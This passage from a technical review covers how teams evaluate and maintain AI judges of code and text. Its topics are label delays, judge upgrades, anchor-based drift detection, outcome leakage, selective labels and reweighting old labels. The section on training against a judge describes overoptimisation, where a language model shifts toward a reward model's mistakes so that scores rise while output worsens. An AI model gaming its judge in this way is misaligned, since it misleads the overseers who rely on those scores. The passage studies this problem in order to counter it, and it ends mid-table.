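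Because every copy answered the same questions, easier questions can't explain the later copies' improvement. But the experiment doesn't show that fresh outcomes caused it. Eight rounds of training on last year's questions might have helped as much. The models could also find betting odds during their searches, so some of the gain may come from learning to look them up.

A one-day delay is also too short to show how much delay hurts performance. At the drift rate in the earlier example, the delay term would be 0.1 points instead of 9, far too small to measure with 500 questions.

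FutureWorld shows that a system can store forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and still use them for reinforcement learning. A longer wait would make the learning harder, because GRPO learns from a model's own recent attempts. In FutureWorld, the model starts Tuesday's forecasts half an hour before it learns from Monday's, so it has had one update since making Tuesday's forecasts by the time it learns from them. With daily updates and a 90-day delay, it would have had about 90, and many of the stored forecasts might no longer resemble anything it would produce.

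A longer delay would also require a different rule for unresolved questions. A system that checks each question once and discards those still unresolved loses about a third of them, even when the questions are only about the next day. Han and colleagues leave the use of later outcomes to future work.

### A changing world and an improving AI system

Every outcome-trained model in these studies did better on later cases than its untrained version. In areas that change at the pace of research topics or daily news, outcomes from the past year or so are clearly worth learning from. How quickly they lose value is much less certain, because only Gong and colleagues compared older and newer training labels on the same test, using 120 pitches from one field.

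Improvements in AI systems can cause a different kind of drift. The judges in these studies assessed published papers and world events. Forecasts don't affect events such as the weather. Research does change, but for decades a clear, well-argued abstract has been a sign of careful work because it took some skill to write. A new language model can write an equally good abstract for a poor idea. A judge that had learned to trust clear abstracts could then lose accuracy in a few months, even if its citation labels had stayed useful for years.

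Tong and colleagues came closest to this situation when they used their Qwen3-4B judge to train a larger model to propose research ideas. The larger model wrote several ideas for each prompt, the judge compared them in pairs, and the ideas that won most often received the highest reward. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. When the untrained Qwen3-4B was the judge during training, the figure was 73.0 percent, so training the judge on citations added 8.5 points.

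Nobody has carried out these ideas, so they have no outcome labels. The panel's majority vote was correct on 84.4 percent of the citation pairs, but those pairs consisted of published papers. Its accuracy could be quite different on ideas from a model trained to win a judge's approval.

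## What do old outcomes say once the judge has been replaced?

Companies often switch language models, so they may replace a judge before they know the outcomes of its verdicts. In the code-review example, the company has already replaced the model by the time the labels for its verdicts arrive in June.

The old judge's track record doesn't carry over to the new one. If 3.8 percent of the old judge's approvals proved defective, the new judge's rate could be higher or lower, because it may approve different changes. But the team can still give the March changes to the new judge and compare its verdicts with the outcomes they already have. This takes hours, whereas outcomes for new changes take 90 days.

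Suppose the old judge approved all 1,000 changes it saw in March, and 38 proved defective. When the new judge rescores the same changes, it rejects 24 of the 38 defective ones and 40 sound ones. It approves the other 936, of which 14 (1.5 percent) are defective.

The new judge lets through fewer defects than the old one, but it is right about fewer changes overall (946 compared with 962). Which judge is better depends on how much worse a missed defect is than a needless rejection. Because both judges scored the same changes, the team can use McNemar's test to check whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The new judge alone was right about 24 changes, and the old judge alone about 40. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time.

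The 1.5 percent still describes March's conditions, so drift affects it like any other estimate from March's labels.

### What to store with each case

The team should give the new judge the same inputs the old judge had. By June, the codebase contains the reporting service, so a judge that reads the current code may well reject the column rename from March. The stored outcome is "no defect", so the team would count the rejection as a mistake, even though it would be the right verdict on the same rename made in June.

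Version control preserves the March code, but it doesn't record which files the judge opened or what its searches returned. Besides the dates, the outcome, the state of the codebase, and the versions of the judge and the coding agent, the team should therefore store:

- the change, its description, and all the surrounding code and search results that the judge read;
- the prompt, the sampling settings, and the rule that turns the judge's response into a verdict;
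- the judge's full response, its score, its verdict, and whether the change landed, including any human decision to overrule the judge.

An experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows why it matters to save a judge's full response. Pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. In one pairing, the final verdicts were 32 percentage points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't saved the responses, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from correcting these default votes.

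### How far do scores move when the judge changes?

For *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) made 14,882 calls to old and new versions of several judges. Most calls scored research proposals they had derived from machine-learning conference submissions. The 48 anchors, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels, were 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones, and 24 ordinary ones.

The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations. It also compares how each pair of versions ranked the wider pool of proposals, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column gives τ for two runs of the same version, because a judge doesn't always give the same proposal the same score.

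| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | τ between versions | τ within a version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 0.66 | 0.82 (new version only) |
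| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Newer judges weren't consistently stricter or more lenient, and Gemma's shift on the wider pool could be due to chance. Rankings from different versions always agreed less than rankings from the same version, so a new judge also disagreed with the old one about which proposals were best.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals in the wider pool the same score, which is the worst problem and is not visible in the average. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped to separate sound anchors from flawed ones. Only the final score had stopped being informative, and rewording the prompt partly fixed this.

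The shifts don't seem to come mainly from extra knowledge in the new models. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, the gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is within the noise.

Results on one kind of work may not carry over to another. In a smaller test, the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges scored 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug. Qwen's scores barely changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 was much more lenient than its predecessor, averaging 6.83 instead of 5.04, but it no longer gave nearly everything the same score. A team that had tested it only on proposals would have rejected a usable code judge. Using it with the old approval threshold, however, would have meant approving far more code than before.

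A new judge also isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on sets of human judgments. On three sets where the judge picked the better of two answers, they tested each model against the next in its series, for 18 tests in all. After correction for the number of tests, only two gains were significant, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. On one of the sets, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. No two successive MiniMax releases differed by more than 2.2 points. The tests could have missed small real gains, and agreement with human preferences isn't the same as predicting outcomes. Still, a team would need to rescore its own cases to find out whether a newer judge makes fewer errors.

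### When to withhold, rescore or calibrate

Zhang and Yang propose a check before a new judge goes into service. It takes about 200 calls on anchors from the team's own kind of work. The questions come in this order:

| Question | Sign of trouble | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the scores still distinguish cases? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
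| Has the order of cases changed? | Rankings agree less between versions than between two runs of either version | Rescore the cases, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the general level changed? | More than 10 percent of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate the scores |

Calibration here means fitting a rule that translates old scores into new ones. For the GPT pair, calibration reduced the share of differing decisions from 33 to 19 percent. For Gemma, every translation rule was less accurate than leaving the scores alone. The new Gemma was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could work for both groups.

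Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them unchanged on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. They applied only the thresholds for score separation and differing decisions, and the recommendation for both pairs was calibration. But the anchor rankings were less consistent between the two GPT versions than within either one, so including the question about order would have changed the recommendation for the GPT pair to rescoring.

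A team with outcome labels usually has a better option than translating scores. Suppose a system with a fixed approval threshold, such as Meta's RADAR, gets a new judge that gives all changes higher scores. The team can rescore old changes with the new judge, find the defect rate at each confidence level, and choose a threshold that keeps defects acceptably rare. Because this method uses outcomes directly, the team doesn't have to assume that the old judge's scores were right.

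### Did the coding agent get worse, or did the judge change?

A planned replacement has a known date, but a provider can update the judge's model without announcing it. If the average score of the agent's changes then drops, the team can't tell whether the agent is writing worse code or the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labeled cases set aside before monitoring starts. The current judge rescores one random anchor after every few new cases. A worse coding agent can't affect these scores, since the anchors never change. If the scores move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

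Two tests run continuously. The main test uses a cheap judge to score every new case and the main judge to score a sample, and it raises an alarm if quality drops on any topic. The anchor test monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors.

Both tests work like a series of bets. For the anchor test, scores run from 0 to 1. Let g be the judge's score minus the human label, plus 1, divided by 2, so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Let q be the average of g for the original judge. To find out whether the judge has become stricter, the test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

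1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the judge scores that anchor. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bets make no profit on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the test runs. With five scoring criteria and separate bets on a stricter and a more lenient judge, there are ten series of bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent.

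Suppose the judge becomes stricter by 0.1. The average of g falls by 0.05, and with λ = 1 the multiplier averages 1.05. Without noise, the wealth would pass 100 after 95 anchors. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five new cases, the alarm comes about 475 cases after the update.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores on new cases, so it can set off the main test before the anchor test. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of new cases to wait after the main alarm before attributing the change to the judged system. The procedure attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within the window, and to the judged system otherwise.

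Li tested this on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 runs for each condition. Each run had 1,200 cases, with a change after case 300. In one condition, a newer Gemini model that scored slightly more leniently replaced the judge. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five cases, the procedure detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 cases, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

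The procedure never attributed the effects of this replacement to the judged system. But the main test detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge mostly raises them, so this condition revealed little about attribution. A second, harder condition used the same judge with a stricter prompt, which lowered scores on most criteria and could set off the main alarm. The table shows how often the procedure correctly identified the judge as the cause.

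| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cases | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| 150 cases | 102 of 120 runs | 119 of 120 runs |
| 300 cases | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

(The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for summaries, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.)

In half of these runs, the judged system had also become worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct answer because nobody can trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. So when the procedure attributes the alarm to the judge, the judged system may still have a problem. The team should rescore recent changes with a judge it trusts before dismissing the alarm.

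Li also tried a rolling z-test, which he describes as standard industry practice, on the same anchor scores. It compares the latest scores with the baseline after every anchor, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. Because those chances add up, it raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3 percent for the betting test.

### What frozen anchors cannot show

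Because the anchors stay the same, we can use them to detect changes in the judge, but not to check whether they still resemble the cases it now receives.

Suppose an update makes the judge wrong about an extra 10 percent of database changes and affects nothing else. If 10 percent of the anchors are database changes, as in the March mix, the judge's error rate on the anchors rises by 1 point. In June, when 40 percent of real cases are database changes, its error rate on real cases rises by 4 points. If the update affects only a kind of change that the new coding agent has just started to write, the judge's error rate on the anchors may not change.

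In Zhang and Yang's results, the anchors overstated Gemma's shift on the wider pool and understated GPT's. Li acknowledges that a single anchor test combining all topics is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

Concept drift makes the anchors harder to interpret. Suppose column renames have become dangerous, and an update trains the judge to reject them. The judge then rejects the renames among the March anchors, which are labeled "no defect", so its scores move away from the labels. The anchor test correctly detects that the judge has changed, but it can't show that the change is an improvement for June.

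Li recommends refreshing the anchors from time to time but leaves open how best to do it. Outcome labels arrive too late for anchors based on last week's changes, so those need labels from human reviewers. When the team adds new anchors, the same judge should score the old and new sets on the same day. Otherwise, the team could mistake a difference between the sets for a change in the judge.

### When the new judge already knows the outcome

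A newer judge has usually been trained on more recent data, which may include the outcomes of old cases. If a March change is in a public codebase, for example, the new judge's training data may include the later repair. When the judge rescores the change, it may appear to predict a defect that its training data already revealed, a problem called leakage.

Leakage can make a new judge look better than the old one even if it isn't. In Zhang and Yang's study, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29 percent of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12 percent. Suppose two judges with these recognition rates each get about 80 percent of unfamiliar cases right and, as a worst case, remember the outcome of every case they recognise. The new judge then scores 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.8 = 85.8 percent and the old one 82.4 percent. The 3.4-point difference would disappear on new cases.

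The real effect is probably smaller, because a judge can recognise a proposal without knowing its outcome. Asking a judge whether it recognises a case is also an unreliable check. Gemma 3 answered that it recognised 36 percent of the proposals but could not identify them.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe similar problems in tests that ask a model to "predict" past events. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but only as a rough guide for users. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 at first said that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.)

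Searches can leak outcomes even if the model doesn't know them. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines returned pages with wrong dates, or pages updated after the date shown. Even a correctly dated page can hint at the outcome, because search engines rank old pages using what became important later. A code judge has the same problem if it searches the current version of the codebase, where it may find the repair, a new test for the bug, or a comment that explains the failure.

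The choice of cases can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 10 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset were trivial for anyone who knew they had already been resolved. Old code changes can have the same problem. A clean label takes 90 days, so if a team rescores only changes whose labels arrived within 30 days, all of them are defective, and a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

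Paleka and colleagues argue that leakage makes published results hard to trust, but they don't claim to have proved that it inflated any of them. The safest test uses a model whose training ended before the outcomes were known. A model's release date is a firmer limit than its stated training cutoff, provided the developer doesn't change the model after release and the model's instructions contain no later news.

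Label delay is useful here because some outcomes are still pending when a new judge comes out. When a judge comes out on 1 September, for example, changes that landed since 3 June haven't completed their 90 days. If the team saves that model and uses it to rescore these changes, the outcomes that arrive later can't have been in its training data. All of these changes have labels by 30 November.

The team has to leave out changes that had already failed by 1 September, since the judge might have information about those failures. The remaining defects surfaced more slowly, so this test can't measure how well the judge catches defects that cause a crash on the first day. To measure that, the team needs changes that land after the release. Those changes can start to provide evidence within days, although their clean labels still take 90 days.

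### Changes that the old judge blocked

The 1,000 changes at the start of this section all have outcomes because the old judge approved everything. Changes that a judge rejects normally never get an outcome label. *The selective labels problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the 2017 paper's main example, bail. If a court keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, so testing a credit model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for everyone who applies.

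D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system people want to improve. For code review, this makes a stricter new judge much easier to evaluate than a more lenient one. The team has an outcome for every approval if the new judge approves only changes that the old one also approved, but it has no outcomes for newly approved changes that the old judge blocked, which are the approvals it most needs to check.

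The standard remedy is to give more weight to the outcomes of changes that the old judge rarely approved. In this example, the old judge saw 1,000 changes of three kinds.

| Kind of change | Submitted | Approved | Defects among approved | Weight of each approved change | Estimated defects among submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine edits | 800 | 800 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Database changes | 150 | 30 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
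| Login changes | 50 | 0 | unknown | undefined | unknown |

Among the 830 approved changes, 22 were defective, or 2.7 percent. This is too low for the submitted changes as a whole, because the old judge blocked most of the risky ones. It let through one in five database changes, so each of those outcomes stands for five submissions. With this weighting, the estimated defect rate for routine edits and database changes together is 46 out of 950, or 4.8 percent. (The estimate for database changes still rests on only 30 outcomes.)

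Weighting can't help with login changes, because there are no outcomes to weight. Between none and all 50 could be defective, so the defect rate for all 1,000 submissions lies between 4.6 and 9.6 percent. If a new judge approves all 50 login changes, along with 700 changes that the old judge also approved, 10 of which are defective, then between 1.3 and 8 percent of its approvals could be wrong. A model could estimate the defect rate for login changes from the other kinds of change, but the old outcomes couldn't show whether the estimate was right.

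Weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it is normal under selective labels for some kinds to have no chance, because people screen out the clearest cases every time. Weighting also requires the approved and rejected cases of each kind to be equally risky. Suppose the old judge had approved the 30 safest database changes, and 40 percent of the 120 it rejected would have failed. The true number of defective database changes would then be 54, not the weighted estimate of 30. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to get a single estimate instead of a range.

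An AI judge makes it easier to compare similar cases, because a team can store everything the judge reads. A human decision-maker may act on something that nobody wrote down, such as a defendant's manner in court. But if an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, there are some inputs it never approves. The more exactly the team describes each change, the fewer approved changes it can compare with the rejected ones.

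De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes with the experts' decisions. If experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the model learns from their shared prediction as though it were the outcome. They tried this with calls to a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate. It made little difference to overall performance on the real data, but it helped considerably in a partly simulated version where the workers' confident rejections were correct by design.

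Using an old AI judge's verdicts to teach a new judge is risky. Agreement among experienced people is some evidence that they are right, but one model can repeat the same mistake every time. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge instead of one, accuracy rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the votes tended to be wrong on the same cases. If the old judge wrongly blocked every login change, the new judge would learn to do the same.

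A better source of evidence is a second judge that makes different decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have approved a case that another rejected. A company replacing its judge can get this evidence by randomly assigning changes to the old and new versions for a few weeks. If the new version approves login changes that the old one would have rejected, the company can see their outcomes for the first time, though it still has no outcomes for changes that both versions would reject.

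To learn about those, the company could release a small random share of the low-risk changes the judge rejected, monitor them closely, and keep an easy way to undo them. It should record each change's probability of release, which determines its weight. Changes to login code may be too dangerous to release this way, so the team would have to test them in an isolated copy of the system or have people inspect them. Neither method shows exactly what would have happened in real use.

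## Can outcomes from older AI systems train a judge of newer ones?

In the code-review example, the labels that arrive in June describe the old coding agent's changes, but the judge now reviews the new agent's. Those labels are still useful if the new agent makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one, but if its mistakes are different, a judge trained on them may look for the wrong things.

Researchers can study this question without waiting for outcomes by using problems with known answers. They can label the work of old and new systems on the same day, train one judge on each set of labels, and compare the two judges.

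### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) had nine language models answer every question in two datasets 20 times. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. On the mathematics problems, the four weaker models were right 17 to 26 percent of the time and the five stronger ones 42 to 50 percent. The stronger models are mostly newer, so the two groups stand in for an old and a new generation.

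Each case pairs a right and a wrong answer to one question, both from the same model, and the judge has to pick the right one. As in the citation tests, the judge scores only if it is right with the answers in both orders, so guessing gives 25 percent. Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o wrote several verdicts with explanations for each training pair, and the answer key determined which verdicts were correct. The judges learned from these verdicts in one of three ways:

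- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the correct verdicts.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes correct verdicts more likely relative to wrong ones.
- The combined recipe (SFT+DPO) does both at once.

Write J_old for a judge trained on the weaker models' answers, J_new for one trained on the stronger models' answers, and Acc_old and Acc_new for accuracy on each kind of answer. The paper's two main measures are

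FutureProof = Acc_new(J_old) − Acc_old(J_old)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_new(J_new) − Acc_new(J_old).

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it judges new answers instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage is how much more accurate the judge would be on new answers if the team had trained it on new answers. The table gives the results for the combined recipe, in percent and percentage points.

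| Questions and judge | Untrained, new answers | J_old, old answers | J_old, new answers | J_new, new answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepScaleR, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepScaleR, Mistral-24B | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | −6.2 | 5.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Ministral-8B | 25.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 47.1 | −1.1 | 3.2 |
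| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-24B | 36.3 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 57.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 |

Across all recipes, FutureProof ranged from −0.9 to −6.2 points on DeepScaleR and from −0.1 to −1.8 on MMLU-Pro. It was negative in all 15 combinations of judge, recipe and question set, but each test had 2,500 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

The untrained judges also did worse on the stronger models' answers, so these falls are weak evidence that the trained judges' training had become outdated. On DeepScaleR, the untrained judges lost 3.5 points on average and the trained judges lost 3.6. The simplest explanation is that the stronger models' answers are harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are more convincing.

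RefreshAdvantage is better evidence, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in every combination, from 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. It was smallest with supervised fine-tuning alone, which also usually produced the least accurate judges.

Training on labels from the newer models raised accuracy a few points more than training on labels from the older ones. That difference is small compared with the benefit of training at all. For Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, training on old answers raised accuracy on new mathematics answers from 38.0 to 65.2 percent, and training on new answers raised it to 71.1 percent. The old labels thus provided 82 percent of the gain from the new ones. Across all 15 combinations, the median was 86 percent. The lowest figure was 47 percent, for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, and the rest were about 75 percent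 or higher.

As with the citation judges, some of that gain comes from learning to give the same verdict in both orders. Even so, a team with only the old agent's labels should probably train on them instead of waiting for new ones.

Training on new answers did little harm to the judge's accuracy on old ones. On the weaker models' mathematics answers, J_new scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than J_old, and on MMLU-Pro it scored about the same or slightly higher. A company that runs both agents during a changeover could therefore use one judge, trained on the new agent's work, for both.

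### Updating an old judge

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They took judges already trained with DPO on the weaker models' mathematics answers and trained them for one more pass on the stronger models' answers. This takes about a third as many steps as training a new judge.

| Judge, accuracy on unseen questions | J_old, new answers | After the update, new answers | J_new, new answers | J_old, old answers | After the update, old answers |
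| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

Updating the old judge achieved about half the gain of training a new one for Llama-3.1-8B, about a sixth for Mistral-24B, and none for Ministral-8B. Singh and colleagues write that the remaining advantage of a new judge approaches zero for the two Mistral models, but it is 4.3 and 3.7 points by the accuracies they report.

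FutureProof improved for all three judges. For Mistral-24B it went from −3.2 to −0.8, but most of that change came from lower accuracy on old answers. FutureProof is a difference between two accuracies, so it can improve when a judge gets worse on old answers. Accuracy on the new agent's changes is a more direct measure of whether an update worked.

One training pass may not have been enough, since the judges trained from scratch had three. The update also used only new answers, which may explain why the two Mistral models lost some accuracy on the old ones.

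### What answer keys leave out

The labels in this experiment came from answer keys, so they were available immediately. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it or when. Only the mix of answers changed between the two generations, so the experiment tests covariate shift, not concept drift.

The choice of questions probably also favours the old labels. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and Singh and colleagues kept only questions that had pairs from both generations. This excludes problems that no older model solved and problems that no newer model got wrong. But people often give a new coding agent tasks that the old one couldn't do, where unfamiliar mistakes are likely.

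The judges also scored lower on questions that were not in their training data. With the combined recipe, the Mistral-24B judge trained on new answers scored 81.3 percent on questions that had appeared in its training data with different answers, and 71.1 percent on new questions. The other two judges lost about 6 points. These losses are about as large as, or larger than, the advantage of fresh labels.

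The judges may have partly memorised the solutions. A code judge could similarly memorise that changes to a certain file used to fail, which helps as long as the agent keeps editing that file. The team should therefore test the judge on tasks it hasn't trained on to find out how well old outcomes transfer. Otherwise the team will overestimate how useful the judge will be when the new agent starts on a different part of the product.

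### When the judged system trains against the judge

In the shelf-life study, the newer models weren't trained to get favorable verdicts from the judges. But many language models are trained against a judge, called a reward model. People compare pairs of a language model's responses, and the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

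As the language model changes, its responses look less and less like the ones people compared to train the reward model. Training also favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the language model is likely to shift towards the reward model's mistakes. Eventually the scores may keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), an early study with small models, measured how fast a reward model loses accuracy. It used artificial tasks in which a program could calculate the true quality of any response. One task was to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. The reward model learned from 50,000 comparisons of responses generated before reinforcement learning began, and then stayed fixed. On most tasks its accuracy fell as the language model trained, at some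 points to near the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The method the paper is named after keeps training the reward model on new comparisons of the language model's current responses. The reward model started with 1,600 comparisons and received another 1,000 to 4,000 during training. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose. So a few thousand labels on current outputs did more to keep the reward model accurate than tens of thousands on old ones.

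A fixed reward model could also seem to get worse because, as the language model improves, the two responses being compared become closer in quality and harder to rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because the updated reward model was usually more accurate than the original at the same stage of training. In a more realistic test with chatbot conversations, updating made less difference and helped mainly early in training.

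In the artificial tasks, a program supplied the new labels immediately. But a coding agent trained against a judge would change many times before 90-day outcomes arrived, so a team would need a correction that uses only the labels it already has.

### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting is one such correction. It reweights old cases to match the new system's work, as the team reweighted March's changes to match the June mix.

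Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled defects from the old agent and wants to know what share of the new agent's defects its judge would catch. Of the old defects, 900 are type A, in which the program crashes on empty input, and 100 are type B, in which two processes overwrite each other's data. The new agent usually handles empty input correctly, so only 20 percent of its defects are type A and 80 percent are type B.

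The weight of each old case is the new share of its type divided by the old share:

- type A: 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22
- type B: 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

The 900 type A labels now count as 200 cases and the 100 type B labels as 800. If the judge catches 95 percent of type A and 60 percent of type B, it caught 91.5 percent of the old agent's defects. The weighted labels give an estimated catch rate of 67 percent for the new agent, which is correct if each type is as hard to catch as before.

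This estimate is much less certain than one from 1,000 of the new agent's own defects, because most of it depends on 100 labels. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of ordinary, equally weighted labels:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155.

The 1,000 old labels therefore give about as much information as 155 labels from the new agent. In this example, the standard error of the catch rate is 3.9 percentage points with the old labels, compared with 1.5 points with 1,000 new ones.

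The effective sample size depends mainly on how many examples the team already has of the error that is now common. In the next table, the new mix stays at 20 percent A and 80 percent B.

| Type B among 1,000 old labels | Weight of each type B label | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1.6 | 735 |
| 100 | 8 | 155 |
| 10 | 80 | 16 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

When type B is rare in the old labels, the effective sample size is only about 1.6 times the number of type B labels, and more type A labels add almost nothing. If the team finds and labels another 100 type B defects, the effective sample size roughly doubles, from 155 to 308, so 100 well-chosen labels can add about as much as the 1,000 old ones did.

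The team also has to know the new mix, which is harder to measure for errors than for kinds of change. It can count database changes as they arrive, but it can't count type B defects until someone finds them. It could estimate their share by inspecting a random sample of the new agent's work, though that estimate would have its own error. If the true share of type B were 60 percent instead of 80, the judge would catch 74 percent of the new agent's defects, and the weighted estimate of 67 percent would be too low.

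### Weights for a language model's responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate weights without sorting errors into types. Each old label records that people preferred response a₁ to response a₂ for a prompt s. Its weight is

w = [π_new(a₁ given s) · π_new(a₂ given s)] / [π_old(a₁ given s) · π_old(a₂ given s)],

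where π(a given s) is the probability that a language model writes response a to prompt s. A pair that the new model is more likely to write than the old one gets a weight above 1. The reward model then trains on the old labels again, with each case's contribution to the training error multiplied by its weight.

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer a₁. Both cancel because Ackermann and colleagues assume they are the same for the old and new models. In code review, concept drift breaks the assumption about preferences and leaves an extra factor in the ratio that nobody can calculate until new outcomes arrive.

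Calculating the weights requires no new labels, so a team can do it as soon as it has the new model. The team also needs the old model's probabilities, which is another reason to save them or keep the old model available. A team that buys its coding agent from another company may not have access to those probabilities. It could instead use weights for broad kinds of change, or a similarity search like the one in Importance Weighted Memory Sampling.

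Reweighting helps training most when the judge is too simple to fit every kind of case well, because the weights then determine which kinds it gets right. A flexible judge with plenty of labels for each kind can learn them all without weights. But to estimate the judge's accuracy on the new mix of cases, the team needs the new proportions even if the judge is good.

Exact weights for whole responses are often unusable. If two responses contain 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and each token is 1.2 times as likely under the new model, the pair's weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, which outweighs the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. A largest weight of 8 would need 64 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. That is a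 worst case, and the loss in the worked example is only a factor of about 6.5.

To avoid extreme weights, they raise each weight to a small power, 0.001 in the main experiments, which turns 83 million into 1.018. The result is much more stable, but the weighted labels barely differ from the unweighted ones.

### Does reweighting improve the trained system?

Ackermann and colleagues trained language models in rounds to summarise Reddit posts. In each round after the first, they reweighted the original labels towards the language model's current responses, retrained the reward model, and continued the reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled the training pairs and judged the final summaries against reference summaries.

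The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model's summaries won. Standard training uses one reward model throughout.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
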